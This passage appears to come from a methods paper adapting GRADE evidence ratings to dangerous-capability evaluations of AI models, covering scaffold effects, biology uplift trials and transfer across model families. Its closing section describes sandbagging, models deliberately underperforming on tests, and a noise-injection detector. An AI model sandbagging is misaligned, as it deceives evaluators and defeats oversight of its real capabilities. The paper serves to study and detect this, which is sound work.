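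Larger gaps occur in programming. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. METR found no such advantage for the same model, but it used different tasks and compared Claude Code with a different scaffold. Hardware may also explain gaps between results from different evaluators. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that computing resources alone can change scores by more than the few points that often separate leading models.

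*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and stated its hypotheses in advance, as Core GRADE recommends. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. This 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software error. If those count as failures, the largest gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.7 is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference.

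Most of Starace's predictions were wrong. Scaffolds mattered no less for more capable models on the harder questions, and planning first did not help with tasks that involved reading files. Raters may therefore struggle to find a credible explanation for even a large gap between scaffolds.

The gaps in hacking-related tests can be even larger. In Shi and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of tasks with Claude Code and 10.0% with Terminus 2. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested one mid-range model with five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. Two scaffolds solved 15 each, two solved 10 each and one solved 7. The weakest scaffold had a limit of $10 and 100 turns per run, which may explain its score.

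The effect of scaffolds varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds, and agreement ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. Small differences between scaffolds in programming tests are therefore a poor reason to use only one scaffold in a hacking test.

### The best scaffold and the average

Suppose a model scores 38%, 44% and 61% with three scaffolds, on 150 tasks each, and the decision threshold is 50%. Under Core GRADE, reviewers without a credible explanation for the differences would pool the scores and lower certainty by one level. As with weak elicitation, the average would hide the best result. The average is about 48%, which is below the threshold, but an attacker could use the third scaffold, with which the model scores 11 points above the threshold.

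Pooling results makes more sense across medical trials than across scaffolds. If a drug worked unusually well in one trial and nobody knows why, doctors do not know what to copy. A scaffold is software, so an attacker who gets hold of it can copy it without understanding why it works.

Checking which side of the threshold most results fall on can fail for the same reason. If the threshold for Qwen3.7-Max were 25%, its scores with three of the four scaffolds would fall below it. Raters could reasonably decide that most of the evidence agreed and not lower their certainty rating, even though the model passed 30% of tasks with Claude Code.

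The proposed adaptation therefore uses the best score among the scaffolds available to the named attacker. The average score is still useful for other claims, such as those about how well the model performs for people who use a typical range of scaffolds.

An attacker could also try several scaffolds in turn. In the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the best single scaffold solved 15 challenges, and four scaffolds solved 17 between them. When agents in those four scaffolds shared their findings as they worked, they solved 19. But each scaffold attempted each challenge only once, so using four scaffolds also meant four attempts. One scaffold with four attempts might have improved as much.

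### Selection error

Choosing the best score can produce the opposite error. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 4 points. The one that comes out on top will usually have been lucky, and its score will be about 4.7 points too high on average:

average excess = standard error × average highest value in k draws from a standard bell curve

For five draws that highest value averages 1.16, and 4 × 1.16 is about 4.7. The excess grows as evaluators try more scaffolds.

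| Equally good scaffolds tried | Average excess in the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 6.2 |

If the model's true score is 48% with every scaffold and the threshold is 50%, a single test score would exceed the threshold about 31% of the time. With five scaffolds, at least one score would exceed it about 84% of the time.

These figures assume that the scaffolds' errors are independent. When all the scaffolds face the same tasks, their errors are partly correlated, so chance inflates the best score less. The inflation is also smaller if one scaffold really is much better than the rest, as the 61% score in the earlier example suggests.

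Small tests are especially prone to this error. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's average score by up to 0.267 on 15 customer-service tasks, or four tasks. If a model succeeds about half the time, four equally good scaffolds would show a gap of roughly that size between the highest and lowest scores by chance, although the gap would be smaller if the scaffolds tended to pass and fail the same tasks.

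Evaluators can correct for the bias from selecting the best-scoring scaffold by retesting that scaffold on new tasks. Repeating the original tasks would reduce some of the noise but would not show whether the scaffold merely suits those tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing and adjusting a scaffold on a small set of tasks, then running the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set.

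*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested seven scaffolds with each model. It used one set of tasks to choose a scaffold and another for the final score, and it also kept tasks with the same grading template in the same set. Otherwise, a scaffold that happened to suit one template could have gained an advantage in both the selection and the final score.

Raters should use the retest score alone, because averaging it with the first score would bring back some of the luck. If the threshold is 50% and the best-scoring scaffold gets 61% at first and 57% on enough fresh tasks, the results still support the capability claim. Lower scores from other scaffolds are then no reason to reduce certainty. If the retest score is 47%, the first score no longer supports the claim.

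An inability claim is false if the model has a confirmed score above the threshold with any scaffold the attacker could use. If every score is below the threshold, raters compare the unexplained gaps between scores with the distance from the best score to the threshold. Suppose a model scores 8%, 12% and 33% with three scaffolds, and the threshold is 40% (invented figures). The best score is 21 points above the next best, so another scaffold could plausibly add the missing 7, and raters would lower certainty from low to very low. They would not lower it for scores of 8%, 10% and 12%.

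Better scaffolds may also appear after the evaluation. *HarnessFlow* (2026) used an automated search to design scaffolds and scored them on separate test tasks. Across six benchmarks, these scaffolds scored an average of 10.89 points higher than a basic scaffold.

Core GRADE does not lower certainty for inconsistency when there is only one study, because there are no other results to compare it with. For the same reason, an evaluation with a single scaffold would not lose certainty for inconsistency. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a test of the AI model Beam on 50 hacking challenges and acknowledges that a stronger scaffold would likely raise its scores. Raters should treat that as weak elicitation, under risk of bias, and should not infer from the lack of conflicting results that other scaffolds would produce similar scores.

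## Indirectness: from test tasks to real harm

A sound test can still give only indirect evidence about a real threat. If a model answered hard virology questions correctly, with no leaked answers, no cheating and a generous token budget, a regulator still would not know whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

### The question asked and the study carried out

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the best available evidence and any of the four parts of the reviewers' question. Reviewers judge it by what happened in a study, not by what the researchers planned. In one trial, 901 smokers received either the drug nortriptyline or a placebo to help them quit, but four weeks after their quit day only 59% of the drug group were still taking it. The trial is therefore direct evidence about the effect of offering the drug but only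 indirect evidence about the effect of taking it.

Reviewers lower certainty only when they expect a difference to change the result by an important amount. They then lower it by one level, or occasionally by two. Guyatt and colleagues consider such a change unlikely for most differences between patients, because a drug's relative effect tends to be similar across groups. They consider it more likely for differences in treatment, even more likely when a new drug is tested against a poor comparator, and most likely for differences in outcome.

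Indirectness is easy to confuse with inconsistency. If some trials enrolled old people and others enrolled young people, reviewers can compare the results, and any unexplained disagreement is inconsistency. If every trial enrolled young people, the evidence about older patients is indirect, and reviewers have to reason from biology and similar cases, which is less secure than comparing results.

Two-level reductions mostly involve surrogate outcomes. A surrogate is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, usually because it is quicker or easier to obtain. For example, severe kidney disease can disturb calcium and phosphate in the blood, which may lead to broken bones. Trials that measured only calcium and phosphate would lose two levels of certainty as evidence about fractures. Trials that measured bone density might lose only one, because density is probably a better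 guide to fractures. Treatments that improve a surrogate often turn out to have less effect than expected on the outcomes patients care about.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities cannot let anyone commit the harm, so almost all of their outcomes are surrogates.

### Four mismatches in tests of AI models

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies, mostly randomised trials. The practitioners described problems with all four parts of the question.

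The tested model may differ from the one in the claim. Developers sometimes update models and safeguards without announcing it, and one practitioner saw the same model start refusing more requests. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the result applies to a changing product rather than one fixed model. A result from another developer's model is even less direct evidence.

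Test participants may also differ from the people who would misuse a model. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives and constraints. Skill with AI varies too. One practitioner expected someone who had never used a chatbot to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

A weak comparator can make a model look more useful than it is. Drug companies have sometimes gained from the same effect. Guyatt and colleagues describe eight trials that compared newer antipsychotics with an older one, haloperidol, given at well above its recommended dose, which made the new drugs' side effects look mild. In uplift studies, some control groups get basic web search, while others get human experts or different software. The right comparator depends on what an attacker would otherwise use.

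Finally, the test task is a proxy for the real harm. Evaluators usually have to study one route to a harmful result, and one practitioner warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Another practitioner, who worked on a hacking study, doubted whether its practice environment was realistic enough for the result to matter.

### From knowledge questions to written plans

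The evidence in biology varies in how directly it relates to real harm. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks, and warn against comparing the uplift estimates directly because the tasks are so different.

Knowledge questions are the test tasks furthest from real harm. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. This is good evidence that the model can provide knowledge virologists need, but the test didn't require anyone to use the answers.

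*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested people using models rather than models alone. Across its eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices if they had longer. The study was small, and ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of being assigned at random.

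Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with it, even when the task is only to answer a question.

Studies of written plans measure something a little closer to real harm. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study in which 100 participants answered questions about creating biological threats. Access to GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly compared with the internet alone, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND likewise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans written with and without a model.

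The difference in results could come from the tasks, the models or both, because both planning studies date from 2024 and the participants in the question study used much newer models. The results therefore don't establish that uplift shrinks as tasks get closer to harm.

### The laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is much closer to the real activity. It tested whether models help novices with laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous.

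The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All of them had a four-hour lesson in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The random numbers came from a public source, which made tampering easy to detect.

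The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and neither could ask anyone for help by email or chat.

The researchers registered the main outcome before the participants began work. They registered the detailed analysis plan later and lowered one task's success threshold after the trial, but they did both before they knew who was in which group. Participants knew their own group, since a chatbot is easy to tell from a search engine, but the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

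The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. The table gives the ratio of the two groups' success rates, and a ratio above 1 means the model group succeeded more often.

| Outcome | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
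|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring small volumes | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

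Every interval includes 1, so none of these results is statistically significant. The strongest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner (interval 1 to 11 days). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a ratio of 1.28 (interval 1.02 to 1.63). But the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one result like this could be due to chance.

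They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had less statistical power than its designers intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

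The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The exception was the last step of DNA assembly, which was also one of the three tasks that counted towards the main outcome. Someone who measured only early progress would have seen a consistent advantage for the model group and might have expected more of its members to finish. Early progress is a surrogate too, though too few participants finished to show that it was misleading.

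Even this trial gives somewhat indirect evidence about real harm. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. They also never had to connect the tasks into one project.

### A smaller study at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

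On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 26% of the time. A second attempt brought the total with the model to four. The paper gives the total without the model as three, but its own counts add up to two.

The researchers acknowledge that the study lacked statistical power. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the internet group had help beyond the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to separate the two groups well. The task in the larger trial was too hard, and hardly anyone in either group finished it. An uplift trial needs a task that some people can complete but most cannot, and neither team found one in advance.

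### Guidelines for better trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines, several of which would reduce indirectness or at least make it easier to judge. Under these guidelines, researchers should keep the model version fixed, define participants by both their expertise and their skill with AI, and justify the control condition. They should also say where their findings do not apply, for example in a GRADE-style evidence profile.

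Their statistical advice is harder to apply to safety questions. For new claims about AI's effects, they recommend a significance threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to reduce false positives. The stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss, which may be acceptable for a claim that AI improves productivity, but missing real uplift in weapons work could be much worse than a false alarm. Their advice to consider equivalence tests is more useful for a claim of no important uplift, because these tests require researchers to show that any effect is smaller than a stated margin.

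The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better research.

### Whether novices were the wrong participants

One objection to the laboratory trial is that it tested novices, when people with scientific training are the greater worry. A trained person can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so a model may become dangerous in their hands first. Some past attackers had scientific training, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. But there are far more novices than specialists, so even a small increase in each novice's chance of success could matter.

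The objection matters more for some claims than for others. About half the participants came from biological fields and another third from other sciences or engineering, so they are a fair match for the people in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, though slightly inexperienced. But a trial with novices provides almost no evidence about CB-2, which concerns scarce experts.

The researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed the models' effect (p = 0.27). But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and only among people with little experience.

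GRADE also presumes that effects are similar across populations. This is less convincing for AI, because a model's help depends on the user's questions and judgment, whereas a drug works whether or not the patient understands it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, and they want evaluators to report uplift separately for each group. Raters should presume that a large difference in expertise matters unless a study has shown otherwise.

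Participants' skill with AI raises a similar problem. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture or an unfamiliar machine might have been an easy way to get help. The trial is direct evidence of what happens when novices get access to models, but only indirect evidence of what they could achieve by using them well.

The same distinction arises in cancer screening. In a trial of more than 84,000 people, an invitation to have a colonoscopy reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a reduction of 45% for people who actually had the procedure. The first figure suits a government deciding whether to send invitations, and the second suits a patient deciding whether to accept one. Similarly, a developer needs something like the first figure for typical users and something like the second for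 a determined attacker. However, the second kind of estimate usually has a higher risk of bias, because people choose whether to take part. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have produced more uplift.

### Whether the models were out of date

The other objection is that the results were old when they appeared. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

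Medicine had a similar problem during the covid-19 pandemic. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. These drugs bind to the virus's spike protein. The omicron variant, which spread later, had a different spike protein, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised it much less well.

No trials had tested the drugs against the new variants. A panel nevertheless decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence, that the drugs were very unlikely to work, and that doctors should not use them. The trials had been well run, and their findings about the earlier virus still stood, but they were now poor evidence about the patients doctors were treating.

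The laboratory trial's age similarly weakens a claim about current models, but not a claim about how much mid-2025 models helped novices at the time. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues also say that a trial's results do not automatically apply to future generations of models.

The comparison also suggests how to tell when evidence no longer applies. The antibody panel relied on laboratory evidence that the mechanism behind the old results no longer worked, rather than on the age of the trials. Evaluators can look for similar evidence by giving the old and new models the same inexpensive tests of whatever held participants back. In the novice trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which may be why they did not help with assembling DNA. If a newer model rarely makes those mistakes, raters have a specific reason to expect a different result from a new trial. If it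 makes them just as often, the old trial is still fairly informative. These tests also use surrogates, so they can show that an old result is unreliable but cannot replace a new trial.

The new variants made the antibody drugs less effective, so old evidence of benefit became unreliable. New AI models, by contrast, are usually more capable, so old evidence of no important uplift becomes unreliable. Old evidence of uplift generally still holds, unless the developer has added safeguards or removed the relevant knowledge.

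Evidence can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people get better at using AI. The control condition also changes as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and software. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same group of people might perform differently six months later.

Like AI models, glucose monitors improve so quickly that many studies test obsolete devices. Reviewers for diabetes technology guidelines have either excluded those studies or kept them and lowered the certainty of the evidence for indirectness. Keeping older studies makes more sense for AI, where excluding every trial of an older model could leave no trials. Guyatt and colleagues consider even very low certainty evidence better than none.

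### Rules for lowering certainty

The table proposes rules for AI evaluations. They follow Core GRADE's principle that the reduction should depend on how likely the mismatch is to change the result, but the specific categories extend Core GRADE.

| Mismatch | No reduction | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version or safeguards | Same version and safeguards | Newer version with similar results on tests of what held users back | Newer version that does much better on those tests, or that nobody has compared |
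| Users | Similar expertise and skill with AI | Moderately different expertise or skill | Novices in the study but specialists in the claim |
| Comparator | What the attacker would otherwise use | A weaker alternative that might explain part of the uplift | An alternative so weak that it might explain all of it |
| Task | The main steps of the real activity, done together | Separate practical exercises, or a realistic practice network | Knowledge questions or written plans |

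As with risk of bias, raters apply these reductions only if the mismatch could make the claim false. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of trials that compared the cancer drugs interferon-alfa and sunitinib. Patients who got worse on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib, which should have narrowed the gap between the groups. The sunitinib group still did better, so reviewers did not need to lower their certainty that sunitinib was the better drug.

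By the same reasoning, a weak comparator undermines a claim of uplift but not a claim of no important uplift, because a model that barely improves on a poor alternative should improve even less on a good one. Removing safeguards for a trial also does not undermine a claim that the public version provides no important uplift, since the public version should be less helpful. If an old model gave novices important uplift, raters can usually apply that finding to a more capable successor without a reduction.

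When a study has several mismatches, raters add up the reductions, to a maximum of two levels. Without that limit, a careful laboratory trial with three small mismatches would be rated below a question set with one large mismatch. The limit also lets the other domains affect the final rating.

Suppose a model clearly outscores virologists on new, well-written questions about laboratory problems. The evidence that the model can answer such questions starts at high certainty and stays there if no other domain raises concerns. Raters lower the certainty two levels, to low, for the claim that the model can guide someone through the laboratory work. If evaluators then test the model's advice in separate laboratory exercises and people succeed by following it, the new evidence would lose only one level, and certainty in that claim could rise to moderate.

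## Whether evidence transfers between model families

Raters will often have a good study of one company's model but need to make a decision about another's. Suppose fine-tuning raises Model A's score on a hacking test from 30% to 49% (invented figures), and raters want to apply this result to Model B, from a different developer. They might infer that weak elicitation also affects Model B's score, that it makes the score too low, that the error is about the same size, or that fine-tuning would correct it.

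Raters need separate evidence to infer whether the presence, direction, size and remedy of a validity threat carry over to another model family. It is easy to believe that Model B would also do better with more effort, but much harder to know whether it would gain 2 points or 40. With sandbagging, raters also need to know whether a detector that works on one family works on another.

### Subgroup differences and indirect evidence

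GRADE's distinction between inconsistency and indirectness applies to two model families much as it does to young and old patients. If researchers have studied both, raters can test whether the effect differs between them, which GRADE calls a subgroup difference. If every study used Claude models and the claim is about a Gemini model, raters have to reason from how the threat works, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure. If researchers have studied several families but not the one in the claim, the evidence is still indirect, but the spread in results between the tested families suggests how different a new one might be.

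Core GRADE limits which subgroup differences reviewers should look for. If earlier research gives no reason to expect different effects in two groups, reviewers combine them. If reviewers are confident that the effects differ, they ask separate questions from the start. If they suspect a difference but are unsure, they combine the groups and also test a prediction about which group will show the larger effect. Such predictions can easily be wrong. In one review that Guyatt and colleagues describe, the reviewers expected early HIV treatment to do worse in tuberculosis patients with few CD4 immune cells. The results suggested the opposite, although chance could explain that (p = 0.12).

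Raters can rarely predict which model family will gain more from a technique, and when they can't, Core GRADE would have them combine the families' results. The proposed adaptation keeps each family's results separate because a regulator usually has to decide about one model, and an average across families could hide how that model behaves. If there is good data on the model the claim is about, raters use that data and don't need to infer from other families.

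### GRADE's default for patients

By default, GRADE does not lower certainty for differences between patients, which depends on relative effects being stable. Guyatt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a treatment that cuts a risk by a third. The risk falls by 10 percentage points for high-risk patients and by only 1 for low-risk patients, but the relative effect is the same.

Evidence may lose only one level of certainty even when it comes from clearly different patients. Mechanical heart valves require long-term treatment with blood thinners, and reviewers wanted to know how much extra bleeding this causes in people on dialysis. The direct evidence had very low certainty, so they turned to five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, who bled 2.99 times as often with the drug (interval 1.46 to 6.13). They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Guyatt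 and colleagues also warn that indirect evidence encouraged misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin early in the covid-19 pandemic.

The default may not suit AI models. Patients share a common biology, but developers choose a model's architecture, data and training, and can change all three between releases. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we cannot assume a test measures the same thing in every language model, a property called measurement invariance. Developers fine-tune their models to different degrees on different data, so the same score may not reflect the same ability. The paper argues this without measuring it, but several recent studies compare model families directly.

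### Why log-odds are a better scale than percentage points

Before asking whether an effect is constant across families, raters need a scale on which a constant effect would look constant. Percentage points are a poor choice, because a model that already scores 95% cannot gain 20 points. Ratios fail too. A rise from 30% to 49% multiplies the score by 1.63, which would take a model from 85% to 139%. Log-odds avoid both problems:

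log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate as a fraction. A gain of 0.8 in log-odds raises a success rate of 30% to 49%, but raises one of 85% only to 93%. Gains of 19 and 8 percentage points can therefore be the same effect in log-odds.

*Humains-Junior* (2025), for example, gave four models the same structured prompt for a test of factual accuracy. The last column converts their results.

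| Model | Ordinary prompt | Structured prompt | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 85.3% | 11.8 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 93.3% | 5.0 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | 74.0% | −0.3 | −0.02 |

GPT-4o gained more than twice as many points as Gemini, but the two gains are close in log-odds, so most of the difference in points comes from Gemini's higher starting score. The Claude models gained little on either scale. But the researchers used only 100 questions and called the results exploratory, so chance could explain much of the variation.

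Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested how well log-odds predict the results of new combinations of models and scaffolds. He modeled the log-odds that an agent solves a task as depending on the model, the scaffold, the particular pair and the task's difficulty. He predicted 36 SWE-bench Verified runs using only runs of the same model with other scaffolds and the same scaffold with other models. The average error was 7.4 points, compared with 13.7 points for a rule that added raw percentages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the errors were 4.1 and 12.1 points.

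These results favour log-odds, but the comparison is somewhat biased against percentages because the raw rule uses each scaffold's average score, which partly reflects which models people ran with it. The average of the same model's other runs predicted the SWE-bench results about as well (7.2 points).

After comparing families in log-odds, raters convert the result back to a percentage, because decision thresholds are usually set as scores. GRADE reviewers similarly apply a relative effect to each group's starting risk. If Model B scores 60% and raters expect a gain of 0.8 in log-odds, its projected score is 77%. The conversion is rough when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%.

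### Elicitation and prompts

AISI says current elicitation methods are "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". It gives no figures for this, but Starace's comparison of scaffolds on GAIA includes some. The planner-actor-reviewer scaffold beat ReAct by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, by 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It added only 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5, and neither gain was clearly more than chance.

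The different starting scores do not explain this. Opus gained 1.4 in log-odds, while Gemini gained only 0.3, going from about 69% to 75%. Starace concludes that the benefit depends on model family, not on how capable the model is.

That explanation is only moderately credible by Core GRADE's criteria. It is supported by the fact that all five models were given the same questions in one study, and chance is very unlikely to explain why scaffolds affected them differently (p < 0.0001). But that test compared five models, not three families. Starace had predicted that capability would matter and noticed the family pattern only afterwards. The study also included only one model each from Google and OpenAI. ReAct's different tools may explain part of the Claude models' gain.

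In preliminary results, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. This is another sign that the best scaffold for one company's models may not be the best for another's.

The effect of a change in prompt can vary as much within a model family as between families. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025) asked models to classify what was happening in teaching dialogue, with and without worked examples in the prompt. It scored their agreement with the correct labels using kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Adding examples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa from 0.38 to 0.57, but raised that of its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, only from 0.48 to 0.54. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.48 to 0.58, while GPT-5 and o3 barely changed. An evaluator who left out examples because they barely helped GPT-5 would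 have underestimated Claude's performance.

Fine-tuning has different side effects in different model families. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on the same data with the same settings, then measured what the models had lost. The table gives relative changes after training on instruction-and-answer examples, half of them on legal topics.

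| Ability | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −11.3% | −4.3% | Stable |
| Willingness to attempt underspecified tasks | −54.9% | −17.5% | Little affected |
| Performance in other languages | Little affected | Up to −29.4% | Substantial loss |

Larger models were not consistently more robust. The researchers were adapting the models to professional work, not trying to reveal hidden abilities. Still, an evaluator who fine-tunes a Gemma model to get its best performance should check whether the training has made it refuse more often, even if the same procedure was harmless for Qwen.

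### Combinations of model and scaffold

If scaffolds helped every model equally, raters could measure a scaffold's effect on one model family and apply the result to the others. Bulut tested whether they do by dividing the variation in agents' ability into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the particular combination of the two.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Particular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
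| SWE-bench Verified, where models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The pair's share is statistically clear but small, partly because the models on these leaderboards differ so much from each other. On SWE-bench, a typical pair effect was 0.56 in log-odds, which would move a model from 50% to either 64% or 36%, easily enough to cross a decision threshold. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with the scaffold from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored 26% with that scaffold and 38% to 39% with two others.

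Some of this apparent mismatch is noise. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found three submissions that paired EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. The scaffold had probably changed between submissions. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold. Teams also choose models and scaffolds together, so neither analysis can show what causes the differences.

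Rankings of models transferred better than exact scores. When Bulut compared two models in the same two scaffolds, their order reversed in only 2 of 15 cases, and the gap between the models was small in both. Related models can still respond differently to a change of scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task with three of the four scaffolds and by three tasks with the other, although with 15 tasks this difference could easily be luck.

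To find out whether a scaffold suits a model in general or only on one benchmark, researchers need to test the two together on several benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes that model-scaffold pairs are tested this way less often than models alone, so its estimate of this effect is relatively weak.

### Sandbagging and its detectors

Researchers have induced sandbagging in several model families, so raters have no reason to assume that any family is immune. How readily models sandbag may depend on their ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that when researchers told models what score to aim for, those better at following instructions and reasoning were more susceptible.

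Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested one sandbagging detector across the Llama, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek families. They added random noise to a model's weights and measured its score again. Noise normally makes a model worse, but in a sandbagging model it can disrupt the deliberate underperformance before it damages the ability itself, which raises the score. Their measure is the best score with noise divided by the score without it. The table shows results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

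| Model | Ratio when trying | Ratio when told to underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| Phi-3 small | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Phi-3 medium | 1.05 | 2.58 |

The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every model and benchmark tested, so the direction of the effect transferred between models, but its size did not. The three Phi-3 models alone cover almost the whole range of effect sizes. Part of this variation is arithmetic, because a model that suppresses its score further has more room to recover.

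Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise sandbagging from this ratio, and it was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training data. But they left out one model at a time rather than a whole family. When they tested Phi-3 mini, for example, they had already trained the classifier on data from the other two Phi-3 models. Its accuracy on a new family could be lower.

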